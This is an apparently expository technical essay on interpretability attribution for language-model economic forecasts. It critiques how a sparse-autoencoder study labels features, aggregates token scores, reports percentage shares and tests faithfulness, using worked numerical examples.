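The autoencoder's 131,072 features cover subjects from finance to cooking and sport. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common. Chen and colleagues instead began by choosing 46 topics, such as leverage, inflation and tariffs. They then had a GPT model write short phrases on each topic in the style of a financial journalist, and recorded Aₖⱼ, the average activation of feature j over the phrases for topic k.

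The next step measures how specific a feature is. From each Aₖⱼ they subtracted the feature's average over all 46 topics, set negative results to zero and divided by the total. This gives shares πₖⱼ that sum to one over the topics. The labelling score is

sₖⱼ = Aₖⱼ × πₖⱼ

and each feature goes to the topic where its score is highest. For example, a feature with an average activation of 4 for inflation, 2 for monetary policy and 0 for everything else has shares of 0.67 and 0.33. Its labelling scores are 2.7 and 0.65, so it goes to inflation.

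The first of two filters removes features that respond to too many topics, using the entropy of their shares, a measure of how widely the shares are spread. The limit is lenient. It corresponds to an even spread over about ten topics, so a feature that responds equally to nine can pass, and its whole contribution then counts towards one of them. The second filter keeps the highest-scoring features in each topic until they make up 80% of the total labelling score of that topic's candidates. This leaves 7,278 features, an average of 158 per topic. The weights wₖⱼ are these features' labelling scores, rescaled to sum to one within each topic.

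The phrases are synthetic, so no information from the news sample or from later returns can leak into the labels. But each feature's weight depends only on how strongly it responds to these phrases, so a feature can have a large weight and little effect on forecasts, or the reverse.

The researchers checked the labels by steering, which means artificially raising a feature's activation. They steered the top three features of each topic, one at a time, and asked the model to name three financial or economic concepts. The answers matched the label in nearly every topic. Steering towards derivatives, for instance, produced words such as "option" and "straddle". This is good evidence for the features they tested, but they tested at most 138 of the 7,278. They also steered as strongly as they could without making the text incoherent, so the results are weak evidence of what a feature does at its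 ordinary activation in a forecast.

### Adding up tokens

An article with 800 tokens contributes twice as many terms to the first formula as one with 400. If the typical term is the same size in both, the longer article gets twice the score and has twice the influence on the monthly average, although there is no reason to expect its log odds to be twice as large. The actual difference in scores may be smaller, because extra text takes attention away from each token and may shrink the gradients.

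Dividing by the number of tokens would remove this advantage, but an article with one decisive sentence would then score lower if its author added background, even if the forecast stayed the same.

An article's length can affect its total score even with Shapley values, which are complete. Suppose an output is 1 when three particular tokens are all present and 0 otherwise, and two of the tokens are in article X and one is in article Y. Each token has a Shapley value of 1/3, so adding up the tokens gives X 2/3 and Y 1/3. If we treat each article as a single input, each gets 1/2, because the output is 1 only when both are present. The two procedures always agree in an additive model. In a model with interactions, an analyst has to decide what counts as one input before computing the scores, because the sum of an article's token scores can differ from the score it gets as a single input.

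The prompt gives the article first and then names the quantity to forecast. Gemma's computations for a token do not depend on later text, so the activations at the article's tokens are identical for all fourteen questions. Chen and colleagues define the sum over the article's tokens, so any difference between an article's scores for employment and for the S&P 500 must come from the gradients. The differences in activation that they found for the BNY Mellon article must come from later tokens, such as those of the question, which this sum does not cover.

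### Averaging before or after taking absolute values

If a feature scores +2 in one article and −2 in another, its monthly average is 0, which is its net effect on the month's average log odds. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 2, the typical size of its effect on one article.

In the following invented case, one feature is active over three months with two articles each.

| Month | Article scores | Average | Average of absolute values |
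|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2, −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | +2, +2 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1, −1 | −1 | 1 |

Taking absolute values before any averaging gives an overall score of 1.67. Taking them after averaging within each month gives 1, and taking them only after averaging over all three months gives 0.33. The score falls because taking absolute values later lets more opposing effects cancel.

Chen and colleagues describe their main results as taking the absolute value after averaging scores by month and combining features into topics. Opposing effects therefore cancel across the tokens in an article, the articles in a month and the features in a topic, but not across months or across the topics in a theme. Their appendix on all fourteen quantities instead describes averaging the monthly feature scores over the sample and then grouping them, and does not mention absolute values. If they followed that order,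 a topic that raised forecasts in booms and lowered them in recessions could have a score close to zero.

Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and gradient times input are all linear in the output, so the signed average of a feature's scores over several articles equals its score for the articles' average output. A topic with a monthly score of zero therefore had no net effect on the month's average log odds. It may still have strongly affected every article, with positive and negative effects that cancelled, so the monthly score can be misleading about which topics the model used.

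Average log odds may also differ from the monthly forecast. Chen and colleagues forecast by averaging the model's answers of increase, decrease or uncertain over the news. Suppose three articles have log odds of +6, −1 and −1, and the model answers increase once and decrease twice. The average log odds are +1.3, but the average answer is −0.33 if an increase counts as +1 and a decrease as −1. An attribution based on the average log odds would then explain a rise when the forecast is a fall.

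Absolute values also have a drawback, because random variation can no longer cancel out after they are taken. Suppose a topic's article scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The absolute value of the monthly average will typically be about 0.08 in a month with 100 articles and about 0.16 in a month with 25. A topic with no systematic effect therefore still gets a positive score, which is larger in months with fewer articles.

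Data from another text model show how much the sign of a word's score can vary. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, computed integrated gradients for a model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture of a kitchen. They averaged each word's scores over its occurrences in 48 transcripts and five training runs. For "okay", the signed average was −0.52 and the average absolute score was 0.58, so the word nearly always counted against dementia. For "cookies", the figures were 0.11 and 0.30, so its sign often changed. The average score for "cookies" had a standard deviation of 0.19 across training runs, so some of this variation comes from the runs rather than the context.

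Across the 163 words frequent enough to include, the signed averages had a mean of −0.0015 and the absolute averages had a mean of 0.0724. That gap overstates how inconsistent individual words are, because some of it comes from words that consistently support a dementia prediction cancelling out words that consistently oppose one.

### Combining features into topics

Because the weights within a topic sum to one, a topic's score is an average of its features' scores and does not grow with the number of features. If one topic has 300 features that each contribute 0.01 to the log odds and another has 30 such features, their total contributions are 3 and 0.3, but both topics score 0.01.

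Averaging feature scores is defensible if the number of features is an accident of how the autoencoder was built, although averages depend on such accidents too. Suppose one feature contributes 0.2, and a larger autoencoder represents the same concept with two features contributing 0.1 each. The sum stays at 0.2, but the average falls to 0.1. Averaging also breaks completeness, because the topic scores no longer add up to the contribution of the selected features, let alone to the change in the forecast.

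The number of topics in a theme affects its total, because Chen and colleagues add absolute topic scores within each theme. Corporate finance has 13 topics, while investment and portfolio management has 7. If all topics had the same average magnitude, corporate finance would get nearly twice the total only because the researchers divided it into more topics.

### What the topic scores leave out

The 46 topics contain 5.6% of the autoencoder's features. The other 123,794 do not enter any topic score, however much they affect the forecast. Some of them probably represent things a forecaster needs, such as negation, uncertainty or the tone of an article. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had the model classify about 2.1 million Reuters alerts as positive or negative for a company's shares. Raising one feature for positive sentiment increased the share of positive classifications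 from 67.6% to 77.4%, and lowering it reduced the share to 58.4%. They chose this feature from a public catalogue of labels, and none of their 46 topics is sentiment. Such a feature could also strongly affect the macroeconomic forecasts while being assigned to an unsuitable topic or to none.

Part of the model's internal state is missing from the features altogether. At each token, the residual stream r can be written as

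r = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b + e

Here dⱼ is the direction in which feature j changes the residual stream, b is a constant vector, and e is the reconstruction error, the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If v is the gradient of the log odds with respect to r, then the gradient for feature j is dⱼ · v. Multiplying the whole equation by v gives

r · v = Σⱼ zⱼgⱼ + b · v + e · v

The left side is gradient times input for the whole residual stream at that token. The scores of all 131,072 features add up to only the first term on the right. A small reconstruction error can still matter if the forecast is sensitive to changes in the error's direction. The paper does not report the size of e · v.

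A removal test could show how well the scores predict features' effects. One would set a feature to zero at every token of an article, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the change in log odds with the feature's score. Testing ten features in each of 1,000 articles would take 10,000 extra runs, which is feasible with a model of this size. The paper and its appendices report no such test. The steering experiments test whether labels fit and whether features can change the output, but not whether the features with the highest scores matter most to the forecasts.

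Some discrepancy can be expected. To choose steering strengths for a different task, Chen and colleagues used a gradient to estimate how far a given change in activation would move the log odds. They note that this is a local approximation, and they report the probabilities they obtained because these can miss the target. Setting an active feature to zero can also be a large change.

### Embedding coordinates, words and sentences

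When a method scores input words directly, it must first combine the coordinates of each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the model. Gradient times input gives one product per coordinate. If uₖ is the product for coordinate k and there are d coordinates, the two common choices are

mean = (1/d) Σₖ uₖ

L2 norm = √(Σₖ uₖ²)

The mean is the dot product divided by d. It keeps the sign, so a word can count for or against an outcome. The L2 norm is never negative, and positive and negative products don't cancel in it. If the products for two coordinates are +3 and −3, the mean is 0 and the L2 norm is 4.2. The feature scores described above correspond to the mean, because dⱼ · v adds positive and negative products over all 3,584 coordinates of the residual stream.

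*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) measured how much this choice matters for multilingual classifiers that label one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. Zaman and Belinkov scored the words of an English example and of its translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, matched the words across languages, and computed the rank correlation between the scores. They reasoned that a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar inputs.

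For gradient times input, the correlation was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the L2 norm. For integrated gradients, it was 0.19 and 0.61. A second test deleted the highest-scoring words and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. It showed almost no difference between the mean and the L2 norm. For gradient times input, the average fall was 0.29 with the mean and 0.31 with the L2 norm. With scores computed from the model's loss instead of its top prediction, the mean did slightly better, with 0.31 against 0.30.

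Zaman and Belinkov trust the translation test more, because deleting words creates unnatural sentences and the resulting noise may hide real differences. But agreement between translations is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. A score that only reflected how unusual a word is would also agree across languages, whatever the model did with the word. The near-zero correlation for the mean still suggests that signed word scores can be very unstable.

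Scores based on the L2 norm do not show whether a word raised or lowered the forecast, and they do not add up to the change in output. They may be useful for finding the words a model is sensitive to, but not for dividing a forecast into contributions.

Length affects how token scores add up into sentences, just as it does for articles. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) average token scores within each sentence. If a 30-token sentence contains an inflation figure that scores 0.9 and every other token scores zero, its average is 0.03. A three-token sentence with a single score of 0.3 averages 0.1 and ranks higher, although its total is a third as large.

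When their method removes text, Walker and Ewetz avoid the averaging by removing whole sentences. This is usually better when a sentence repeats itself, for example by giving the same figure in words and in digits, because leave-one-out removes only one version at a time and may score both at zero.

### Forecasts with many future dates

When a forecast covers the next 24 hours, each input has 24 scores, one for each hour. Averaging them understates the effect of a sentence that matters for only a few hours, such as the one about the heatwave. If a sentence moves forecast consumption from the morning to the evening, its signed scores may average to zero, which hides the effect completely.

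*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) keeps scores separate for longer before combining them. It explains models that forecast from number series rather than text. Each past value of each variable gets a separate Shapley value for each future step, so a single forecast on the weather dataset, with 14 variables, 24 past hours and 24 future hours, has 8,064 scores. *TempShap* then averages the absolute scores into two profiles per variable. One shows which past hours matter, and the other shows how the variable's influence changes over the forecast period.

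These scores explain the forecast's squared error once the outcome is known, not the forecast itself. An input with a positive score made the forecast more accurate. To test the effect of dropping signs, Zhao and colleagues ranked the inputs by signed and by absolute scores, then replaced them with their training averages in each order and measured how early accuracy fell. In 27 runs across three datasets and three types of model, the signed ranking beat leave-one-out scores in 26 and the absolute ranking did so in 16.

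An absolute ranking mixes helpful inputs with harmful ones. A signed ranking removes the helpful ones first, so the harmful ones remain and accuracy falls quickly. Its advantage over other methods did not persist when the researchers replaced the removed inputs with estimates based on the remaining ones. Absolute averages are therefore reasonable for showing when a variable matters, but a poor guide to which inputs a forecaster needs.

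### Passing credit through written reasoning

If a model copies a figure from an article into its written reasoning, the article may have little direct effect on the answer. Many methods for explaining generated text apply an attribution method to each token of the answer, keep the scores for the prompt, and discard the scores for the model's earlier output. This leaves out the article's indirect effect through the reasoning.

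Walker and Ewetz keep both kinds of score in an attribution graph. Its nodes are the sentences (or tokens) of the prompt and of the generated text, and its arrows run from earlier text to the later text it influenced. To build it, they apply an existing attribution method to each generated sentence, set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest so that the arrows into each generated sentence sum to one. If A is the matrix of these weights, the total influence along all paths is

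Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The first term contains direct effects, the second contains effects that pass through one intermediate sentence, and so on. Text can influence only what comes later, so the series ends after a finite number of terms.

Suppose a forecast uses two articles, A and B. A sentence of reasoning gets 0.8 of its influence from A and 0.2 from B. The answer gets 0.7 from that sentence, 0.1 directly from A and 0.2 directly from B. Counting only direct effects, B has twice as much influence as A. The graph also counts influence that passes through the reasoning, so A gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66 and B gets 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34.

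Walker and Ewetz tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five attribution methods. One task used math word problems with irrelevant sentences added. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was within 50% of an equal share. The graph improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.44 when they scored sentences by removal, but fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15, with integrated gradients. Equal shares are a sensible target when a calculation needs every number in the problem, but news articles rarely matter equally to a forecast.

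They also deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. The graph did better in all 120 comparisons, which covered the word problems, multi-step questions, and a task of repeating facts from a list. Some margins were negligible, such as 0.184 against 0.185 with a standard deviation of 0.10 across examples. The improvement averaged 16% on the word problems and 11% on the other tasks.

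Setting negative scores to zero loses more information for forecasts than for word problems. If the model writes "30%", a positive score means that an article made the model more likely to write that number, not that it raised the forecast. An article that pulled the model towards 50% gets zero, as an irrelevant one would. Keeping negative scores also causes problems, because multiplying them along a path can reverse their sign repeatedly and make the totals very large. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using scores from sentence removal, the average probability during deletion was 0.19 when scores were clipped at zero and rescaled, and 0.21 with raw scores (lower is better).

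Rescaling also makes the scores of the prompt's sentences add up to one, even when the answer depends mainly on what the model learned in training, so the total is not the difference between the forecast and a baseline. Multiplying weights along a path also treats influence as additive. If the model writes a sentence of reasoning only because two articles appear together, the graph divides the credit for that sentence between them and doesn't show that neither article would have been enough alone.

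The graph also describes only the reasoning the model wrote. Without article A, the model might have written different reasoning and reached the same forecast from article B. Only a new run without A would show whether this happens.

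## What does a percentage share of a forecast mean?

Analysts often turn combined attribution scores into percentages, such as 61% for corporate finance. Percentages are easy to read and put scores of very different sizes on one scale. But analysts divide by different totals, and the choice of total determines whether a reader can still see the direction of an effect, its size, and how much of the forecast the scores leave unexplained.

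### Common ways to rescale scores

Let φᵢ be the score of input i, which may be a token, an article or a topic. The most common normalisation divides its absolute value by the sum of all the absolute values:

absolute shareᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

These shares always sum to 100%. They are proportional to the absolute scores, but they lose the scores' signs and total. Using φᵢ instead of |φᵢ| in the numerator keeps the signs but still loses the total.

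Heatmaps usually divide by the largest score instead:

scaled scoreᵢ = φᵢ / maxⱼ |φⱼ|

Dividing by the maximum keeps the signs and relative sizes of the scores, but it makes every result depend on one extreme score. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the maximum varies a lot from sample to sample and tends to grow with the number of inputs. The largest of 100 random draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. If token scores behaved like such draws, a token with a score of 1 would get about 0.40 in a 100-token article and 0.26 in a 10,000-token article.

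Some variants lose more information. *AttributionLab* (2023) divides positive scores by the largest positive score and negative scores by the size of the most negative one, so readers can no longer compare positive scores with negative ones. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for image models, takes absolute values and rescales them so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. An input with a considerable effect can then get a score of 0.

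Dividing by the net change in the output gives the share that most readers probably have in mind:

share of changeᵢ = φᵢ / [F(all inputs) − F(baseline)]

A positive share means that the input pushed the forecast in the direction of its overall change. The shares sum to 100% only if the scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the forecast's total change. A single share can be negative or exceed 100%.

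The table applies these rules to two invented forecasts. Each has two inputs, whose scores sum to the net change.

| Normalisation | Scores +0.9 and −0.8 | Scores +0.09 and +0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute share | 53%, 47% | 53%, 47% |
| Signed share | +53%, −47% | +53%, +47% |
| Divided by the largest | 1, −0.89 | 1, 0.89 |
| Divided separately by sign | 1, −1 | 1, 0.89 |
| Absolute values stretched to 0–1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
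| Share of net change | 900%, −800% | 53%, 47% |

In the first forecast, two strong effects nearly cancel, leaving a net change of +0.1. In the second, two weak effects in the same direction add up to +0.17. The absolute shares are the same for both forecasts, so they don't show that the first depends on a close balance between opposing evidence, or that its inputs have ten times the effect of those in the second.

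### Rescaling groups to restore the total

Another kind of rescaling aims to make the scores of groups add up. Summing scores within groups preserves completeness if every input belongs to exactly one group. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, worked with genes, which can belong to several biological pathways or to none. They put the genes without a pathway into a residual group, then multiplied every group's score by a common factor:

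rescaled group score = group sum × (sum of all input scores / sum of all group sums)

The paper prints the fraction the other way up, but only this form removes the excess from double counting.

Suppose four features score 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, a total of 2. The first two are in an inflation group, the second and third are in a monetary policy group, and the last is in a residual group. The group scores are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2, which add up to 2.4 because the second feature is counted twice. Multiplying each by 2/2.4 gives 1.0, 0.83 and 0.17. This restores the total to 2, but it also reduces the residual group's score by a sixth, even though its only feature was counted once.

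The same multiplication can make an incomplete method look complete. In the earlier example of four articles, the leave-one-out scores sum to 1.6, while the forecast changes by 2. Multiplying each score by 1.25 makes them sum to 2, but A and B, which repeat the same news, still have scores of zero.

### The percentages in the Financial Brain Scan

Chen and colleagues report absolute shares for their model's forecasts from Wall Street Journal articles. The denominator is the sum of the five themes' average absolute contributions. They also break the leading theme down into topics and report each topic as a percentage of that theme. The last column below converts these figures into percentages of the total.

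| Forecast | Leading themes | Main topics, share of leading theme | Same topics, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA bond rate (yield on the safest corporate bonds) | Financial markets 31%, macro-finance 28% | Fixed income 60% | 19% |
| Real consumption | Macro-finance 34%, corporate finance 30%, financial markets 25% | GDP 48%, quantitative easing 24% | 16%, 8% |
| Real nonresidential investment (business spending on buildings and equipment) | Corporate finance 61% | Investments 48%, capital expenditure 21% | 29%, 13% |

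Fixed income's 60% looks larger than the 48% for investments, but the order reverses when both are shares of the total.

These percentages are all shares of the total absolute contribution of the 46 selected topics. That total excludes the baseline forecast, the features outside the selected topics, and the part of the model's internal state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The 61% therefore does not mean that corporate finance produced 61% of the investment forecast. The published percentages are consistent with the selected topics making up only a tenth of the full absolute contribution, in which case corporate finance's share of the full amount would be about 6%.

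The shares also don't measure accuracy. The model's forecasts of investment had a correlation of 0.59 with those of professional forecasters, while its forecasts of the AAA bond rate had a correlation of 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet the topic shares for bond rates look as sensible as those for investment, with fixed income having the largest share.

A theme's share also partly reflects how many topics it contains. If every topic had the same share, corporate finance would get 28%, and macro-finance and financial markets would get 20% each. Corporate finance's 30% share for consumption is close to that 28%. Its 61% share for investment is more than double, which is much better evidence that the model forecasts investment differently.

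The paper also reports percentages that are shares of excess activation. For the employment question on the BNY Mellon article, corporate finance has 34% and human resources alone has 15%. The researchers took each feature's activation, subtracted its average for that question over all 2019 articles, then subtracted the article's average over all fourteen questions, and set negative results to zero. The calculation uses no gradients, and the appendix states that these percentages are not shares of forecast attribution.

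### What a share can hide

Shares sum to 100% whichever method produced the scores, so they remove a useful warning sign. The four-article example shows how much this matters.

| Method | Sum of scores | Share of A and B | Share of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Shapley values | 2 | 60% | 40% |
| Each article alone | 2.4 | 100% | 0% |

The duplicated pair, A and B, can get anywhere from none to all of the credit. Before normalisation, a reader could see that two of the three sums differ from the actual change of 2. Dividing the scores by that change instead of by their sum would keep the discrepancy visible, because the leave-one-out shares would sum to 80% and the shares from scoring each article alone would sum to 120%.

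An example from Sarpong and Commey shows an even larger gap. The function 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but it is almost flat at x = 1, so gradient times input gives x a score of only 0.034, about 3% of the change. Because x is the only input, its absolute share is still 100%. The brain scan's percentages are also based on gradients, multiplied by activations. If the model's response to a topic has flattened out, that topic's share will be too small and the other topics' shares will be correspondingly larger.

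Shares of the net change avoid this problem but become unstable when the change is small. Suppose a topic adds 0.5 to the log odds in each of three months, and everything else contributes −0.3, −0.49 and −0.6. The net changes are 0.2, 0.01 and −0.1, so the topic's share is 250%, then 5,000%, then −500%. A monthly chart of these shares would mostly show how close the forecast was to its baseline.

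*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), a review of explanation methods in economics, presents completeness as a guarantee that 100% of a predicted deviation is attributed to specific drivers, with no unexplained residual. Exact Shapley values do leave no residual, but this is true by construction, even when most of the deviation comes from interactions.

### When shares are comparable

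The same review says that consistency, another property of Shapley values, allows reliable comparisons between model versions, such as one quarter's model and the next. But consistency guarantees only that an input's score will not fall if its contribution does not shrink in any combination of inputs. It does not guarantee the same for the input's share. Suppose inflation scores 0.6 in the first model and 0.7 in the second, while the only other topic rises from 0.4 to 0.9. Inflation's share falls from 60% to 44%, although its effect has grown. The condition is also hard to verify, because an analyst would have to check every combination of inputs.

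We can still use shares to compare composition. In the brain scan, the articles, features, weights and topics are the same for all fourteen questions, so we can say that corporate finance makes up about twice as much of the selected-topic total for investment as for consumption. Its effect isn't necessarily twice as large, though. If the totals were 0.2 for investment and 1.0 for consumption, corporate finance would contribute 0.12 to investment and 0.30 to consumption.

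Comparisons over time need a common denominator. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) points out that when each heatmap is scaled by its own maximum, the strongest points in each get the same shade, even if the underlying scores differ drastically. It proposes scaling the whole set by one value, preferably the 99th percentile, which is less sensitive to outliers than the maximum. For monthly topic scores, an analyst could divide every month's scores by the average monthly total over the sample. A quiet month would then show smaller values than a crisis month, whereas separate monthly percentages would make the two look equally eventful.

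A topic's average share also depends on how analysts calculate it. Suppose a topic contributes 0.09 out of 0.10 in a calm month and 0.2 out of 1.0 in a crisis month. The average of its monthly shares, 90% and 20%, is 55%. Dividing its average contribution by the average total gives 26%, because the crisis month's larger total gives it more weight. The brain scan's figures, as the main text describes them, are calculated the second way. They better show where the total magnitude came from, while an average of monthly shares describes a typical month.

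Comparing attribution methods is harder because they may measure different things. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found in simulations that methods produce scores of different magnitudes, notably because of their baselines. Normalisation removes the difference in magnitude but not its cause. Comparing models raises a similar difficulty, which also affects tests of explanations. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) reports that the possible range of one common faithfulness measure differs between models for the same input.

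The output scale must also match. Chen, Lundberg and Lee note that analysts can explain either a classifier's log odds or its probability, and that people without technical training often find probabilities easier to understand. In the additive forecaster described at the start, the two articles add 1 and 2 to the log odds, so their shares on that scale are 33% and 67%. Shapley values computed for the probability give shares of 31% and 69%. The difference is small here, but average shares over many forecasts can be quite different on the two scales.

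### What to report beside a share

Economists can report more than a percentage. *From interpretability to inference* (2019) defines a Shapley share coefficient, which averages a variable's absolute share over a sample, adds a sign, and marks its level of statistical significance. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025) uses this coefficient to study inflation. The sign comes from a linear regression of the outcome on the variable, so it can differ from the sign of the variable's score in a particular forecast. A topic that raises some forecasts and lowers others gets only one sign. The 2019 paper also defines a Shapley mean coefficient, which averages the scores without dividing by their total, so it preserves their size.

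The most recent general guidance is the ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in 2026. According to the items that apply directly to shares, researchers should state which output they explain, how they group inputs, and whether the scores they show are signed, absolute or normalised. They should also list the mathematical properties the method satisfies and, for sampled scores, report the number of samples and the variance where feasible.

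A study could follow all ten items on the checklist and still publish a share that readers cannot interpret. No item requires the study to report the denominator or the size of the unexplained remainder. A researcher would have to disclose that gradient times input is not generally complete, but not whether the gap is 3% or 97% of the change. The checklist also has no rule for when readers may compare shares across forecasts or periods. It excludes sparse autoencoders and treats attribution for large language models as an open problem, so it largely does not cover studies like the brain scan by Chen and colleagues, which reports percentages without a total magnitude, direction, remainder or sampling error.

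These omissions are easy to fix for a single forecast. In this invented example, two topics have the scores +0.9 and −0.8 from the first table:

| Part of the forecast | Log odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.0 (27%) |
| Monetary policy | +0.9 |
| Labour market | −0.8 |
| Everything else | +0.3 |
| Final forecast | −0.6 (35%) |

The absolute shares of the two topics are again 53% and 47%. Unlike those shares, the table shows that one topic raised the forecast, the other lowered it, and everything else moved it three times as far as the two topics combined.

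Shares also need a margin of error. When an analyst estimates Shapley values from random orders, the error carries over to the shares. In the four-article example, article A's true share is 30%, and its estimate has a standard error of 13 percentage points after five orders and 7 after twenty. The brain scan's gradients don't use random orders, but its shares depend on which articles and months are in the sample. Drawing years at random with replacement and recalculating the shares each time would show how much they vary. Without this check, it is hard to tell whether the difference between the 31% for financial markets and the 28% for macro-finance in the bond-rate forecasts is larger than chance would produce.

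Using fewer, larger groups makes it possible to report contributions in the forecast's own units. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), which estimates trend inflation from economic indicators with a neural network, divides its inputs into nine groups. Nine groups have only 512 combinations, so the paper evaluates all of them and computes exact Shapley values, which add up in every month. The same approach might work for the brain scan, with its five themes as groups, a sixth group for the unselected features and a seventh for the reconstruction error. Exact values would take 128 runs per article and question, which is feasible for a sample of articles. Switching off whole groups of features could put the model in states it never normally reaches, but the results would at least include the remainder that the published percentages omit.

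## How is the faithfulness of an attribution tested?

Attribution scores can misrepresent the model even when they add up, keep their signs and come with margins of error. To test them, researchers change the input, run the model again and compare the new output with what the scores imply. There are many such tests, and an attribution method that does well on one often does badly on another.

### Removing text and rerunning the forecast

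Suppose a forecaster gives a rate rise a probability of 0.70 after reading four articles and 0.30 after reading none. An attribution method gives articles 1 to 4 scores of 0.30, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which sum to the change of 0.40. Without article 1, the forecast falls to 0.45. With article 1 alone, it is 0.66. These runs are enough for two common tests, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text classifiers in 2020:

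comprehensiveness = F(all text) − F(all text except the top-ranked) = 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25

sufficiency = F(all text) − F(top-ranked text only) = 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.04

High comprehensiveness means that the forecast depended on article 1. Low sufficiency means, confusingly, that article 1 was nearly sufficient to produce the forecast.

Both tests assume that important text supports the output. But an article that lowers a forecast can matter as much as one that raises it, and removing an article that lowers the forecast gives a negative comprehensiveness. Sufficiency has a similar flaw. If article 1 alone produced a forecast of 0.90, its sufficiency would be −0.20. That counts as better than a sufficiency of 0.04, even though 0.90 is much further from the real forecast. It makes more sense to use absolute differences, or to test the articles that raise the forecast separately from those that lower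 it.

A deletion curve extends comprehensiveness by removing the articles one after another, highest score first. An insertion curve extends sufficiency by starting with an empty prompt and adding articles in the same order.

| Number of top-ranked articles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast after removing them | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Forecast with only them | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

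The deletion curve can be summarised by the average fall over its five points, which is 0.27 here, and the insertion curve by the average forecast, which is 0.61. Ranking the articles in the opposite order would give 0.09 and 0.43, so the original ranking scores better on both.

So far the scores have served only to put the articles in order. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also uses their size:

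infidelity = average over removals of (sum of the removed scores − actual fall)²

Removing each article on its own lowers the forecast by 0.25, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The scores predicted falls of 0.30, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, so the infidelity over these four removals is 0.0007. A related test removes random sets of inputs and computes the correlation between the predicted and actual falls. For the four single removals, this correlation is above 0.99.

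The two tests differ in their sensitivity to the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten raises infidelity from 0.0007 to about 2 but leaves the correlation unchanged.

| Test | Result in the example | Better when | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.25 | High | Which texts rank at the top |
| Sufficiency | 0.04 | Low | Which texts rank at the top |
| Deletion curve | 0.27 | High | The whole ranking |
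| Insertion curve | 0.61 | High | The whole ranking |
| Correlation | Above 0.99 | High | Relative sizes |
| Infidelity | 0.0007 | Low | Actual sizes |

A good deletion curve is therefore not evidence that an article contributed 0.30, or 75% of the change. For example, the deletion tests by Zaman and Belinkov and by Walker and Ewetz support the rankings of words and sentences, but not the scores assigned to them.

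### Text with pieces missing

The main objection to these tests is that text with pieces removed is unlike the text the model was trained on. The output may therefore change because the text is unusual, even if the removed pieces were unimportant.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how improbable such text is under Gemma-2b, a small Google model from 2024. They counted an input as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. In single sentences from film reviews, they deleted or replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method scored highest. For the instruction-tuned version of the model, deletion made between 20% and 81% of inputs unnatural, depending on the attribution method. Replacing the tokens with a symbol for an unknown word made over 97% unnatural.

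The share never exceeded about 2% for a version fine-tuned to classify the reviews. This is weak evidence that damaged text is harmless to fine-tuned models. The researchers note that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to style, so the low share may only mean that the model had become poor at distinguishing natural from unnatural text.

The objection therefore matters most for general-purpose models that forecast from a prompt. It is weaker when the test removes whole articles, because what remains is still an ordinary prompt.

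### Editing instead of deleting

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh address the objection by rewriting the important words so that the text stays natural. They trained three other language models as editors, which fill gaps in a text to make it fit a given label. To test an attribution method, they mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and have an editor fill the gaps to fit the classifier's second most likely label. If the classifier's prediction does not change, they mask 20%, and so on up to 50%. A better attribution method should need fewer masked tokens to change the prediction.

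The editors' texts were unnatural at most 11% of the time with the instruction-tuned model. The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked (lower is better) on 200 film-review sentences, with the range over the three editors.

| Attribution method | Fine-tuned Gemma-2b | Instruction-tuned Gemma-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (sum of absolute values) | 32.2–34.8 | 40.3–42.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 33.4–36.6 | 40.8–41.5 |
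| Gradient times input | 40.5–41.8 | 42.9–43.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.7–45.8 | 44.0–45.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1–45.9 | 43.5–44.0 |
| Random scores | 44.3–46.0 | 44.3–44.8 |

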